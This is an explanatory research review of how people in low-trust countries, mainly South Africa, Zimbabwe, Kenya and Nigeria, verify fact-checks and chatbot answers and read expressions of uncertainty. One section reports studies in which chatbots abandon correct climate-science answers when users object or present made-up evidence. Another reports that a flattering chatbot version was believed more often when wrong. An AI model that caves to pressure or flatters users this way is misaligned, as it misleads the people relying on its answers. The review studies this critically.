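The text messages and the empathetic podcast improved discernment most, by 0.12 and 0.14 standard deviations, while the two plain podcasts had almost no effect. In an interview for EGAP's *Mercury Project Spotlight*, the researchers suggested that texts suit people with little time, and that podcast listeners stay engaged only if the hosts show empathy. But people reported listening to all three podcasts about equally. The empathetic podcast may instead have helped people remember more, since its listeners did best on questions about recent fact-checks.

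Payment made a large difference. People who received fact-checks but were quizzed on popular culture gained only 0.11 standard deviations in knowledge of the checked claims, and were no more sceptical of conspiracy theories than the control group. Their results are a better guide to everyday life, where nobody pays readers to remember what a fact-checker or a chatbot told them.

### Better judgement without more checking

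Participants learned more about verifying claims. In the control group, 11% named a reverse image search as a way to check a story, and the fact-checks raised this by seven percentage points. The share who would send a claim to a fact-checker rose by five points from 18%. The researchers' index of verification knowledge counts asking friends or family as a mistake, although asking them can work when they have separate sources.

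Knowing more did not lead people to report checking more often. The text group reported checking slightly less than the control group, whose average was already 3.9 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). That high average left limited room for improvement and may reflect what people thought they ought to say.

Participants did change where they checked claims. More used Africa Check and fewer used news outlets such as News24 and the SABC, and the text group also relied less on the web and social media. *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, describes this as crowding out. Participants who received fact-checks, especially those in the text group, also sent Africa Check more claims to investigate.

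Participants opened only about 11% of the links in the text messages. They had little reason to open more, because the message already gave the verdict and a web page could use up costly data. They seem to have treated Africa Check much as WhatsApp groups treat their go-to person. This is a sensible way to save effort if the fact-checker is reliable, but readers can be misled when it is wrong.

This result is discouraging for AI companies that hope users will catch their systems' mistakes. Participants received links and months of examples of how to check a claim, and many were paid to follow the material, yet they did not report checking more. If people respond to a chatbot in the same way, they could stop checking by other means after a run of good answers, and citations would then protect only the few who open them. The experiment did not test a chatbot, however, and people may trust a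 local fact-checker with a public record more than they trust an AI system.

The results also count somewhat against the prediction that distrust makes people check more. Participants came to trust social media less, but they did not check more often whether what they saw there was true. The drop in trust was small, though.

Bowles and colleagues also planned to test whether naming a source helps people judge a claim. For example, some participants were meant to see the true statement about how COVID-19 spreads attributed to the World Health Organization, and others were meant to see it without a source. Because of an error, participants in nearly half of the recruitment batches saw only one version. In the remaining data, naming the WHO made people's judgements slightly worse, and naming an alcohol research institute beside another true claim had no clear effect. The evidence is too weak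 to support a conclusion about citations, but nothing in it suggests that a respected name makes a true claim more believable.

### Faith in the government

Participants who received text messages reported taking more COVID-19 precautions than the control group. They reported wearing a mask on about 0.25 more days a week and visiting others indoors on about 0.25 fewer. They also seemed more willing to be vaccinated, though that estimate is less certain. None of the podcasts had a similar effect. The overall result for text messages holds after a correction for testing four versions, but it relies on self-reports, and participants may have known which answers the researchers would approve of.

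The evidence that the messages raised faith in the government is weaker. Bowles and colleagues report that text messages raised it, but the confidence interval for that group includes zero. The clearest increase was among people who listened to the short podcast, at 0.12 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.21). Faith also rose by 0.09 among people who received fact-checks but no quizzes about them, even though they had learned much less. Either a glance at the verdicts was enough to change their opinion of the government, or some of these differences are due to chance.

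If the effect is real, a plausible explanation is that Africa Check corrected many false political stories that accused officials of corruption or incompetence. For example, it rejected a claim that a R200 million vaccine tender had gone to a provincial premier's daughter. A reader who had believed several such stories would have had fewer reasons to be angry with the government after six months of fact-checks.

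This makes it harder for any source to earn the trust of people who distrust officials. If most false rumours attack the government, a source that corrects them will keep defending the government, even if every verdict is right. Someone who reads a dozen such corrections from a chatbot might conclude that it works for the state. Members of the political WhatsApp groups that Gondwe studied already dismissed fact-checks as propaganda. A source might reduce this suspicion by correcting false official claims just as visibly, but the experiment did not test that.

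Trusting a government more is also not always an improvement. South Africans had good medical reasons to follow official advice on masks and vaccines during the pandemic, but when Mbeki was president, believing the health minister about HIV could have killed them. The experiment measured whether people's opinions of the government improved, not whether they became more accurate.

### A trusted sender in Zimbabwe

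Three of the researchers behind the South African experiment had worked on an earlier one in Zimbabwe, described in *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (Bowles, Larreguy and Liu, 2020). The WhatsApp messages in the Zimbabwean experiment came from Kubatana, a civil society organisation that has published information on civil and human rights since 2001 and had about 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers. The researchers describe Kubatana as a trusted source because its subscribers had chosen to hear from it.

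The experiment ran for two weeks in 2020, soon after the government imposed a COVID-19 lockdown. In the first week, Kubatana sent a message about how the virus spreads and why keeping a distance matters. In the second, it debunked a fake cure. Subscribers' mailing lists were randomly assigned to receive the message on Monday or Saturday. Kubatana surveyed everyone on Thursday, when only the Monday group had seen it. This gave the researchers a control group without delaying anyone's health information by more than a few days.

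The Monday group scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on factual questions, or about seven percentage points more correct answers. The comparable South African figure is the 0.41 gain in knowledge of the checked claims, because both measure whether people learned what they had just received. The researchers in Zimbabwe did not test whether people became better at judging other claims.

To measure behaviour, they used a list experiment, which lets people reveal something sensitive without admitting it directly. Some respondents saw a list of four harmless activities and gave only the number they had done in the past three days. Others saw the same four plus a fifth, visiting friends or family during the lockdown. Because the researchers assigned the lists at random, the average number of harmless activities should be the same in both groups, so

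share who made a visit = average count on the long list − average count on the short list

Suppose the averages are 2.37 and 2.00. The extra 0.37 must come from the fifth activity, so about 37% made a visit, though nobody can tell which respondents they were. The method assumes that people count honestly and that the fifth activity does not change how they count the others. It can also fail to protect someone who has done all five, because an answer of five reveals that they did every activity.

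In the list experiment, an estimated 37% of the Saturday group had broken the lockdown, compared with 7% of the Monday group. A 30-point fall after one message is remarkable, but list experiments give imprecise estimates. The p-value of 0.47 for the 7% figure implies a standard error of about ten points, so the true share could have been anywhere from zero to about a quarter. If the 37% is similarly uncertain, the fall could have been anywhere from a few points to 57.

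Only 1% to 2% of subscribers answered each survey, 868 responses in all, and the respondents may have been Kubatana's most attentive readers. The survey also came three days after the message, so it didn't measure lasting effects. During the study Kubatana sent three times as many messages as usual, apparently too many even from a trusted sender. Four people unsubscribed, which was unusual for the organisation, and survey responses fell by half in the second week.

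A low-trust country can therefore have sources that people believe and act on. But every subscriber received the messages from Kubatana, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from trust in the sender. To measure that, researchers would have to send the same message under several names, including one that people distrust.

### Do corrections make people doubt true claims?

Critics of fact-checking worry that constant warnings about falsehoods teach people to doubt everything. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested this with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All but a control group saw realistic social media posts containing a fact-check, advice on spotting misleading news or media coverage of misinformation. Everyone then rated several true and false claims.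 Almost all of the posts lowered belief in both the false claims and the true ones. The effects were clear in the United States and Poland, but largely insignificant in Hong Kong.

People already tend to err toward doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. Participants were good at telling true news from false, but better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones, as Mercier would expect.

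Signal detection theory, a set of methods psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, separates better discernment from greater suspicion. Suppose a reader accepts 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones. If fact-checks make her stricter, she might accept 60% and 30%. She believes fewer falsehoods, but she is no better at telling true claims from false ones, and the standard measure of sensitivity stays at 0.78. If she instead accepts 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, she has become more discerning, and her sensitivity rises to 1.05.

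Researchers disagree about which of these happens. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments, with 37,025 participants, that used games and videos to teach people to recognise manipulation. Participants became better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, and did not become more suspicious in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of an earlier reanalysis of eight studies. But another analysis, which pooled individual answers from 30 experiments, suggested that training mainly made people stricter. Games and videos differ from the fact-checks that Hoes and colleagues tested, so neither analysis settles what happens with fact-checks.

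The South African experiment gives more direct evidence, but it included only two true claims. Belief in the first, that alcohol reduces the body's ability to fight COVID-19, fell by 0.13 points on the five-point scale (0.04 to 0.22). Belief in the second, that the virus spreads through the mouth and nose, rose by 0.05, which could be due to chance. Belief in the two false claims fell by 0.18 and 0.06. Bowles and colleagues conclude that confidence in true content did not change systematically. That is fair for the average, but the drop for the alcohol claim is hard to dismiss. The claim resembles the health myths that Africa Check often debunked, so participants may have learned to distrust claims of that type.

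Other results suggest the suspicion was limited. Participants did not trust radio or television news significantly less. In the text group, belief in the alcohol claim did not fall, though that estimate has a margin of error of about 0.15 points.

A small loss of belief in true claims matters more when people encounter many of them. On average, belief fell by about 0.12 points for each false claim and 0.04 for each true one. At those rates, someone who encounters more than about three true claims for every false one would lose more belief in true claims overall than in false ones. The 0.04 drop could easily be due to chance, so this is only an illustration. But Hoes and colleagues point out that true content greatly outnumbers false content on social media, so even a slight increase in general suspicion could do more harm than good.

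## How AI users in Kenya and Nigeria check the answers they get

In a survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, 84.6% said they compared AI answers with at least one other source (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025, *Alignment Debt*). This figure depends heavily on who took part and what counted as checking, so it may not mean that overreliance is rare.

### Who took part, and what troubled them

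The three researchers work for YUX Design, a research and design company. They advertised the survey on X and Facebook and shared it through university, professional and technology networks. Adults could take part if they had used a conversational AI tool.

The researchers received 2,327 responses from Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Senegal, and kept 282 from Kenya and 129 from Nigeria. They excluded Ghana and Senegal because those countries had too few usable responses, but this removed only 66 people. Checks for duplicate, fraudulent and rushed responses probably removed most of the other excluded responses.

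The people who remained were early adopters. About 95% were under 35, 85% had studied beyond secondary school and 79% used AI every day. Most used ChatGPT, and 58% used Meta AI, which is available inside WhatsApp.

The researchers use "alignment debt" to mean the extra work people must do when an AI system does not suit their language, their circumstances or what they need to know. To measure it, they asked respondents what challenges or concerns they had with AI tools, let them choose more than one answer, and sorted the answers into four kinds of burden. The table covers the 385 people whose answers fitted these categories.

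| Burden | Answers that counted | Share affected | Check answers, among those affected | Check answers, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | Misunderstands my accent or language; lacks cultural awareness; biased; judgemental or rude | 51.9% | 86.0% | 82.7% |
| Infrastructural | Needs a stronger signal; loads slowly | 43.1% | 80.7% | 87.2% |
| Epistemic (to do with knowledge) | Wrong answers; misinformation; no sources or reasoning | 33.8% | 91.5% | 80.8% |
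| Interaction | Trouble writing prompts or being understood | 14.0% | 83.3% | 84.6% |

Kenyans reported more trouble with infrastructure than Nigerians (47.0% against 33.9%) and more trouble with prompting (17.4% against 6.1%). The other two burdens were about equally common in both countries, as was checking answers. The Kenyan sample was younger and the Nigerian one had more postgraduates, so the gaps may reflect who the adverts reached rather than differences between the countries.

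Respondents counted as verifiers if they named any outside source they used to check answers, and as non-verifiers if they chose only the statement that they found AI answers satisfactory. Google was the most common source (64.5%), followed by academic or other authoritative databases (24.1%) and Wikipedia (13.9%). These are the habits of educated people with internet access, and they differ from those of the South African WhatsApp groups, where members pooled what they knew or asked a go-to person. Google now shows AI-written summaries above many results, so some people who check a chatbot on Google may be comparing one AI answer with another.

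### Who checks more

Only the epistemic burden was clearly linked to checking. The gap of about 11 percentage points remains statistically significant after correcting for the four burdens tested (p = 0.037), although with a sample of this size the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 17 points. Oyemike and colleagues conclude that people check an answer when they doubt its reliability, not in response to every kind of frustration.

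Checking could also lead to the complaints, because people who check answers are more likely to discover that some are wrong. At least two-fifths of the epistemic group didn't report bad answers and ticked only the most common complaint, that AI tools don't list their sources or explain their reasoning. Someone who cares about sources would notice when they are missing and look for them elsewhere. The researchers' definition of this burden includes answers that are irrelevant to local conditions, but none of the survey options they counted mentioned local relevance, so the 91.5% figure doesn't measure it.

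People with more kinds of burden named more sources on average. The average rose from 1.48 sources with one burden to 1.64 with two, 1.95 with three and 3.50 with all four. Oyemike and colleagues call this a dose-response relationship, but it is weak. The rank correlation between burdens and sources was 0.147, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rankings match perfectly. Only six people had all four burdens, and two of them did not check at all. The typical person with one, two or three burdens named a single source. Burdens and sources were also both counted from lists where respondents could tick several answers, so people who tick many boxes would produce a correlation of this kind even if burdens had no effect on checking.

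Respondents with connection problems checked answers slightly less than others did. The difference could be due to chance, but one would expect it if checking uses up data, as it does in South Africa.

### Why the real figure may be lower

Respondents had to tick only one option to count as verifying AI answers, so the 84.6% would include both a student who looked up a single ChatGPT answer on Google last year and a nurse who checks every dose. A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG used different wording and gives a very different impression. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work admitted relying on its output without evaluating it. Both results can be true, because the same person can check some answers and not others, but neither measures the share of answers people check.

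Respondents may also have exaggerated how much they check, since checking is seen as responsible. Oyemike and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend comparing survey answers with records of what people do. The South African fact-checking experiment recorded whether participants opened links, and those who said they often verified claims opened only about one link in nine.

The sample leaves out people who tried a chatbot and stopped using it. If some of them stopped because checking was too much work, the remaining users would be unusually willing to check. Others may have stopped because they distrusted every answer, and they might have checked more than anyone. The survey therefore cannot show how the people who trust AI least would treat an answer.

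### Does trust reduce checking?

The Kenyan and Nigerian survey did not compare trust with checking. Two studies from 2026 did, though neither focused on a low-trust population.

In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people from online technology communities, most of them students who used chatbots daily. Participants rated their agreement with two statements, one that they generally trust a chatbot's answers and the other that they double-check its information before acting on it. The correlation between the ratings was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). Some people described trusting and checking as separate habits. One wrote that they usually trusted the answer if they had supplied all the necessary data, but always checked it anyway.

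This is good evidence against a strong link among frequent users, but not against a weak one. Pyae used a single question for each measure, which makes relationships harder to detect. Excluding five people who gave every item the same rating changed the correlation to −0.12, which would mean that people with more trust check slightly less, though this could still be due to chance.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded what people did instead of asking them. They recruited 199 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, who installed a browser extension that logged the pages they visited. Each participant answered six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot's answer, with links, appeared beside each question. The answers were right for three questions and wrong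 for three. Participants could send the chatbot more messages, press a button to search Google, or use any other source. They earned a small payment for each question.

Checking depended largely on personal habit. 82 people opened at least one ordinary website for every question, and 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open ordinary websites or consult other AI tools, but more likely to send further messages to the chatbot that had given them the answer. Yazan and colleagues interpret these further messages as people using a chatbot to verify its own claims. However, they counted messages without sorting them by purpose, so some may have been requests for more detail.

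The two studies may disagree because they define checking differently. Suppose trusting users ask the chatbot "Are you sure?" and distrustful ones open a website. Both groups could truthfully say they double-check, so a survey like Pyae's would find no relationship between trust and checking. Yazan and colleagues would find one because they counted the two activities separately. A chatbot's second answer is much weaker evidence than an independent source, since whatever caused a mistake in the first answer may well cause it again.

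Yazan and colleagues give some support to the prediction that distrust makes people check more. But they measured trust after the task, so participants may have reported lower trust because they had looked up an answer and found the chatbot was wrong. In addition, most people who started the survey refused to install the tracking extension, and they were probably more suspicious than those who agreed.

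More checking did not reliably lead to better answers. People who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate. The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict and made the chatbot's wrong answers match the most common mistake in the search results, so a quick search could easily confirm the error. Searching Google would probably work better on simpler questions. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but they did no better on the questions where they used these tools more than usual, so they may just have been better at this kind of task.

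Trusting the chatbot helped people when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. Fact-checks can involve the same trade-off.

### Trust as a relationship

All these surveys treat trust in a chatbot as a belief that its answers are good. Many Africans who work with AI also describe trust in terms of intentions and relationships. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) surveyed 157 people who had grown up in 25 African countries and had a professional or educational interest in AI. Most were recruited through two workshops in 2023, one in Namibia and one in Ghana, and 90% of the respondents had a university degree.

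One question asked respondents to describe briefly what trust meant to them. Some named qualities that would suit a machine, such as reliability and consistency, but many wrote about honesty, loyalty, good intentions and having someone's back. One wrote, "We trust those who have our best interests at heart", and said people distrust those who seem deaf to their concerns. Another called trust a two-way relationship that changes over time.

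Amugongo and colleagues relate these answers to work by the philosopher Cornelius Ewuoso. He argued in 2023 that on an Afro-communitarian view, which understands people through their relationships, a person can trust someone without being certain of their ability, as long as they believe that person means well and will try to do what is expected. Western accounts of trust, he argued, also require evidence of competence. Ewuoso also noted that common translations of "trust" differ in meaning. The Yoruba word *gbekele* is closer to dependability, and the Tswana word *tshepa* means expecting others to behave responsibly.

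The survey fits this account but does not show that Africans differ from other people, because it had no comparison group from elsewhere. Many Europeans would also mention honesty and good intentions if asked what trust means. The question did not mention AI, so respondents may have been thinking mainly of people. Some also included ability in their definitions, including one man who wrote that trust implied capability, goodwill and the fortitude to follow through.

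If many users do think of trust this way, evidence alone will not answer their main question. Kenyan farmers can see from a citation that a claim about maize prices has support, but not whether the chatbot's developer cares about them or would lose anything by misleading them. A user who doubts the developer's motives might also wonder why the chatbot chose that source. Competence still matters, because a well-meaning adviser can be wrong, but proof of competence may not be enough to make someone listen.

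Admitting doubt could help with both concerns. Several respondents associated good intentions with openness, including a willingness to admit failure. So they might take an AI's "I'm not sure" as a sign of goodwill, whereas someone used to evasive officials would see it as self-protection. This is a guess, because Amugongo and colleagues did not show anyone an AI answer.

A chatbot can also easily imitate goodwill. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, half of the participants used a version that praised their questions, added emojis and offered further help. Both versions gave the same factual content, but participants agreed with the friendlier one more often when it was wrong (p = 0.03). The effect was not clear when the chatbot was right, or across all answers together, so the finding needs replication. Still, it suggests that designing AI to seem caring could lead users who value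 good intentions to rely more on the same mistakes.

People can also get the relationship they want from a person who uses the AI, such as a doctor. Among respondents living in Africa, 76 of 111 said they would trust AI used by their local doctor or in a national hospital, compared with 16 of 46 living elsewhere. To explain the difference, Amugongo and colleagues suggest that a local doctor may be someone the patient has known for years, and that Africans abroad know more about racial discrimination in medicine.

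### Do people who distrust institutions trust AI more?

One of the three predictions was that people who distrust their institutions would welcome AI as an outsider. National figures seem to support this at first. In the 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones, and Nigeria was among the most trusting countries. In the 2023 edition, the figure was 57% in South Africa and 16% in Finland, where people trust their institutions and each other far more.

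But trust in AI was higher still in India (75%) and China (67%), where polls usually find high confidence in the government. If distrust of institutions were the main reason for trusting AI, those two countries should have been near the bottom. Emerging economies differ from rich ones in many other ways. Their populations are younger, and many people see new technology as a route to better jobs and services. The surveys also missed people who are not online, and neither edition included Kenya.

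To test the prediction, researchers need to compare people within a country. The closest evidence from the KPMG surveys goes against the prediction. In 2023, trust in AI was most strongly associated with believing that laws and safeguards made it safe, and with having confidence in governments and companies to develop and manage it. This is narrower than general trust in institutions, since someone may think the police are corrupt and still trust a foreign technology company. But it suggests that many people judge AI partly by the institutions behind it.

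The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, has come closer to comparing trust in AI with trust in politicians. Its Global Dialogues regularly ask around 1,000 people from dozens of countries about AI. In 2025, participants on the whole reported trusting their chatbots more than their elected representatives or the companies that make AI. This shows that people can judge a chatbot separately from its maker, as the prediction requires. But people may not trust chatbots *because* they distrust politicians, since the most suspicious participants could trust both less than other participants do and still trust the chatbot more.

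There are some signs of the outsider effect in southern Africa. Amugongo and colleagues cite research in South Africa and Mozambique that links optimism about AI to a belief that it could fix serious problems in local administration and infrastructure. People who see failing services have more reason to hope for this. But hoping that AI will improve a government office doesn't necessarily mean believing what a chatbot says about the government.

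In a survey by Amugongo and colleagues, respondents trusted AI less for government, finance, employment and crime than for weather, industry or languages. The researchers attribute this to the use of personal data. Distrust of the organisations using the AI could also explain the pattern. If so, AI would lose its advantage as an outsider as soon as a ministry or bank adopted it.

Trust also depends on what people want AI to do. *AI use surges, but public remains wary of AI-generated news* (The Media Online, 2026) reports Reuters Institute research showing that the share of people using generative AI to find information rose from 11% in 2024 to 38% in 2026 across six countries. Yet only 12% of people across nine countries were comfortable with AI-generated news. None of the six countries is in Africa, but the gap between use and comfort is a reason to be careful with any single figure for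 trust in AI.

People in Nigeria and South Africa seem to trust AI more than people in most rich countries do, but there is little evidence that distrust of institutions is the reason. To test this convincingly, researchers would need to ask the same Nigerians or South Africans how much they trust their police, courts, news media and chatbots, and control for age, education and how often they use AI.

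### When the user objects

People often test a speaker by challenging what they say. A trader who knows the price of a part will defend it, while one who is bluffing may back down. Users can easily challenge a chatbot in the same way. In Pyae's survey, 74% said they felt comfortable telling a chatbot it was wrong.

Chatbots do badly on this test, even when their first answer is right. In November 2026, University College London and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published a report on AI and climate science. The researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming to be experts, and finally by presenting made-up evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers, according to allAfrica's *AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026), and some could be pushed into denying that carbon dioxide is the main driver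 of climate change.

Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that models' accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection. Together, these figures suggest that a single objection overturns roughly a quarter of correct answers.

Challenging a chatbot's answers is useful only if it abandons wrong answers more often than right ones. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right and the user objects to every answer. If the chatbot abandons 30% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, it keeps 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. The answers it keeps are still 80% right, so objecting hasn't helped the user tell right answers from wrong ones.

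If the chatbot abandons 30% of its 80 right answers and 70% of its 20 wrong ones, the challenge helps, because about 90% of the answers it keeps are right (56 of 62). But 24 of the 38 answers it abandons are also right, because it had more right answers to abandon. A user who takes backing down as proof of a mistake will therefore be wrong 63% of the time. The UNESCO researchers challenged only correct answers, so their results do not show whether models abandon wrong answers more readily, or by how much.

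A chatbot that backs down when challenged can mislead users in opposite ways. A user who objects because they believe a rumour may take the chatbot's agreement as confirmation, while one who is only testing it may decide that it never knew the answer, or that it says whatever people want to hear. One person in Pyae's survey found it "a bit suspicious" when a chatbot apologised and adopted the user's view without proper reasoning. That suspicion is justified, but it could lead people to reject a first answer that was correct.

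Kenyans who ask about climate in Swahili also have about twice as many wrong answers to catch as those who ask in English. The models averaged 78.3% accuracy in Swahili and 88.6% in English, allAfrica reports. Swahili users therefore have more reason to challenge an answer, but how the chatbot responds is a poor guide to whether they were right to object.

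## Expressions of uncertainty: an experiment with bilingual readers

Since a chatbot's response to an objection is little evidence of whether it was right, users have to rely more on the confidence it expresses in its first answer. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested how far readers act on that confidence and whether this varies by language. They used Prolific to recruit 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. All reported at least advanced proficiency.

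Each person saw 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. These were among the hardest geography questions on a trivia website, such as the capital of Kiribati, so few people would know the answers. Under each question was the opening of an AI system's response, such as "I think it's...", with the answer missing. Participants had only this wording to help them decide whether to use the AI's response or look up the answer themselves later.

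Most of the openings were phrases that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, had produced when prompted to express how sure it was. Crowdworkers had rated how certain each phrase sounded. In each language, the researchers used five strengtheners, five hedges, 15 phrases in between (such as "It is most likely") and five plain statements (such as "The answer is").

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
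|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often readers relied on strengtheners | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| How often GPT-4o was wrong when it used one | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

### The risk of relying on a confident mistake

The last row of the table combines the other two. Rathi and colleagues define overreliance risk as the chance that a confident answer is wrong and the reader relies on it anyway:

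overreliance risk = reliance on confident answers × error rate of confident answers

For GPT-4o in Japanese, this is 0.7891 × 0.1485, or 11.7%. Out of 1,000 confident answers, about 150 would be wrong, and readers would rely on about 117 of those.

The risk in Japanese is 1.57 times the risk in English. Readers relied on Japanese strengtheners 1.19 times as often as English ones, and GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong 1.32 times as often in Japanese, so the model contributed more to the gap than the readers did. Its error rates are now outdated because much better models have replaced it. The reader figures are more useful today, since how people interpret "I'm sure" probably changes more slowly than the models do.

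The multiplication assumes that readers rely on wrong confident answers as often as on right ones. That was true in the experiment, where readers could not see the answers. Outside the experiment, a reader who is told that the capital of Kenya is Mombasa may recognize the error and not rely on the answer.

The measure also leaves out how often a model sounds confident. Among GPT-4o's answers that expressed some degree of confidence, 53% of the German ones contained a strengthener, compared with 42% of the English and at most 41% of the Japanese. With this included, about 5.1% of those German answers would be confident, wrong and relied on, compared with at most 4.8% in Japanese and 3.1% in English. Japanese would then no longer have the highest risk from strengtheners. But neither calculation counts the wrong answers that readers accept despite a hedge, and Japanese readers may be most exposed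 to these.

### A hedge that readers take as habit

The same participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. A plausible reason is that Japanese speakers hedge routinely, often to avoid sounding too assertive. GPT-4o also hedged often in Japanese, where hedges made up 59% of its expressions of confidence, compared with only about 4% in English.

A phrase that people use all the time is weak evidence of doubt. The self-protective speaker in the worked example posed the same problem, but that speaker hedged from fear of blame, while people here hedge out of politeness. The study by Rathi and colleagues therefore supports one step in the argument that distrust weakens a hedge, which is that readers discount hedges they have learned to see as routine. It varied language and not trust, so it did not test whether distrust leads readers to see hedges that way.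 It also included no African language.

Participants also relied more on strengtheners in Japanese than in English. If most speakers hedge, someone who doesn't may sound unusually sure. But the table probably exaggerates the difference, because its English figure averages all three groups. French speakers treated French and English phrases much alike, which suggests that they relied on English strengtheners about 55% of the time. In that case, the other two groups averaged about 72% in English, since the overall figure is 66%. If those two groups were similar, the Japanese speakers' rise was closer to 7 percentage points than 13.

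Nobody seems to have published a comparable test with readers of isiZulu, Swahili or Hausa. The results for English may not apply to South African English either. Participants also only had to say they would look something up, without actually doing it. Someone in Soweto with no mobile data left might understand a hedge and still rely on the answer.

### Understanding a hedge and acting on it

Readers can understand a hedge without letting it affect them. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people in the United States sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely Sonia thought rain was, from 0 to 100. Individuals gave quite different numbers, but as a group they ranked the 14 uncertainty phrases in a consistent order. Someone who thought Sonia was a liar could have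 answered just as well, because the question was about her belief, not the weather.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked a similar question about AI answers in seven languages. Ten native speakers of each language read 80 answers and estimated the lowest and highest probability the AI seemed to assign to each. Their ranges averaged 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers perceived more confidence in the most doubtful phrases than the others did.

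Japanese speakers heard less confidence in the most confident phrases than speakers of any other language did. This is surprising because people in the bilingual experiment relied most on Japanese strengtheners. The two groups saw different phrases and did different tasks, so the results may not conflict. But they are a reason not to assume that people rely on an answer in proportion to how confident it sounds to them.

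Terranova and colleagues also dropped six of the 70 readers for failing attention checks. A reader failed by giving a confident phrase a minimum below 40% or a doubtful phrase a maximum above 60%. This rule excludes people who click at random, but it would also exclude a careful reader who had learned that swindlers say "I'm certain" and that officials say "perhaps" about things they know. Studies of hedges may therefore exclude some of the readers who would reveal the most about distrust.

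### After a confident mistake

Readers can also learn to distrust a particular AI system, which Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They first gave 25 people in the United States the same kind of choice that Rathi and colleagues later used. Participants relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when it came with a strengthener or was stated plainly, and looked it up about 90% of the time when it came with a hedge. So a model that states its answer plainly sounds about as sure to readers as one that says it is certain.

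Zhou and colleagues then turned the task into a 50-round game, with 25 new players in each version. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. After each round they learned how they had done. In one version, the AI always used strengtheners for right answers and hedges for wrong ones. Players soon worked this out and made the correct choice 97% of the time.

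In another version, the AI gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Its wording matched its accuracy perfectly in the remaining 30, but players made the correct choice in only 86% of those rounds. When the AI instead hedged five correct answers early on, players recovered fully and reached 98%.

Players who had seen the AI make confident mistakes relied on its hedged answers 9% of the time, compared with 3% in the control setting, even though every hedged answer was wrong. In the worked example, a reader who fears a confident swindler gives a hedge full weight. These players gave it slightly less, as if they had decided that the AI's wording was unreliable in general. That fits the prediction that distrust weakens every signal, but the difference and the groups were both small. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring fifth of players as suspected spammers, some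 of whom may have stopped believing the AI.

### When officials admit doubt

In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published five experiments, with 5,780 participants in total, on how stating uncertainty affects trust in official announcements. The experiments used news about subjects such as unemployment and migration. Participants who were told that a figure was uncertain noticed this, but they trusted the figure and its source only slightly less than participants who were not told. Most of the difference came when the text expressed the uncertainty in words rather than as a numerical range.

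In a 2021 study by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues, more than 13,000 people in the United States and Denmark read descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories, without making people more willing to take the vaccine.

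The most relevant evidence comes from two British experiments that John Kerr and colleagues published in 2022. Participants read either a persuasive message or a balanced one that also covered risks and uncertainties, about COVID-19 vaccines in one experiment and nuclear power in the other. In both experiments, people who began with negative or neutral views found the balanced message more trustworthy.

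These results count against the idea that sceptical people ignore an admission of doubt. However, a Briton who is wary of nuclear power may still trust the courts, the police and most strangers, and Denmark is one of the most trusting countries in the world. The experiments also mainly measured trust in the message or its source, whereas a hedge is supposed to make readers believe a doubtful claim less. Petersen and colleagues found that people trusted the authorities more but were less inclined to follow them. That response is ideal when a chatbot hedges on a wrong answer, but when the advice is sound, it makes people less likely to act on it.

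The experiments also suggest that the form of the admission matters. Petersen's participants responded well to specific drawbacks and badly to vagueness, and van der Bles's participants lost the least trust when they saw a range. OpenAI's 2025 preference for everyday hedges over percentages seems at odds with both findings. A chatbot might sound more candid to a suspicious reader if it said exactly what is uncertain, such as whether a clinic's opening hours have changed since its information was last updated. Nobody has shown that this works for AI in a low-trust country.

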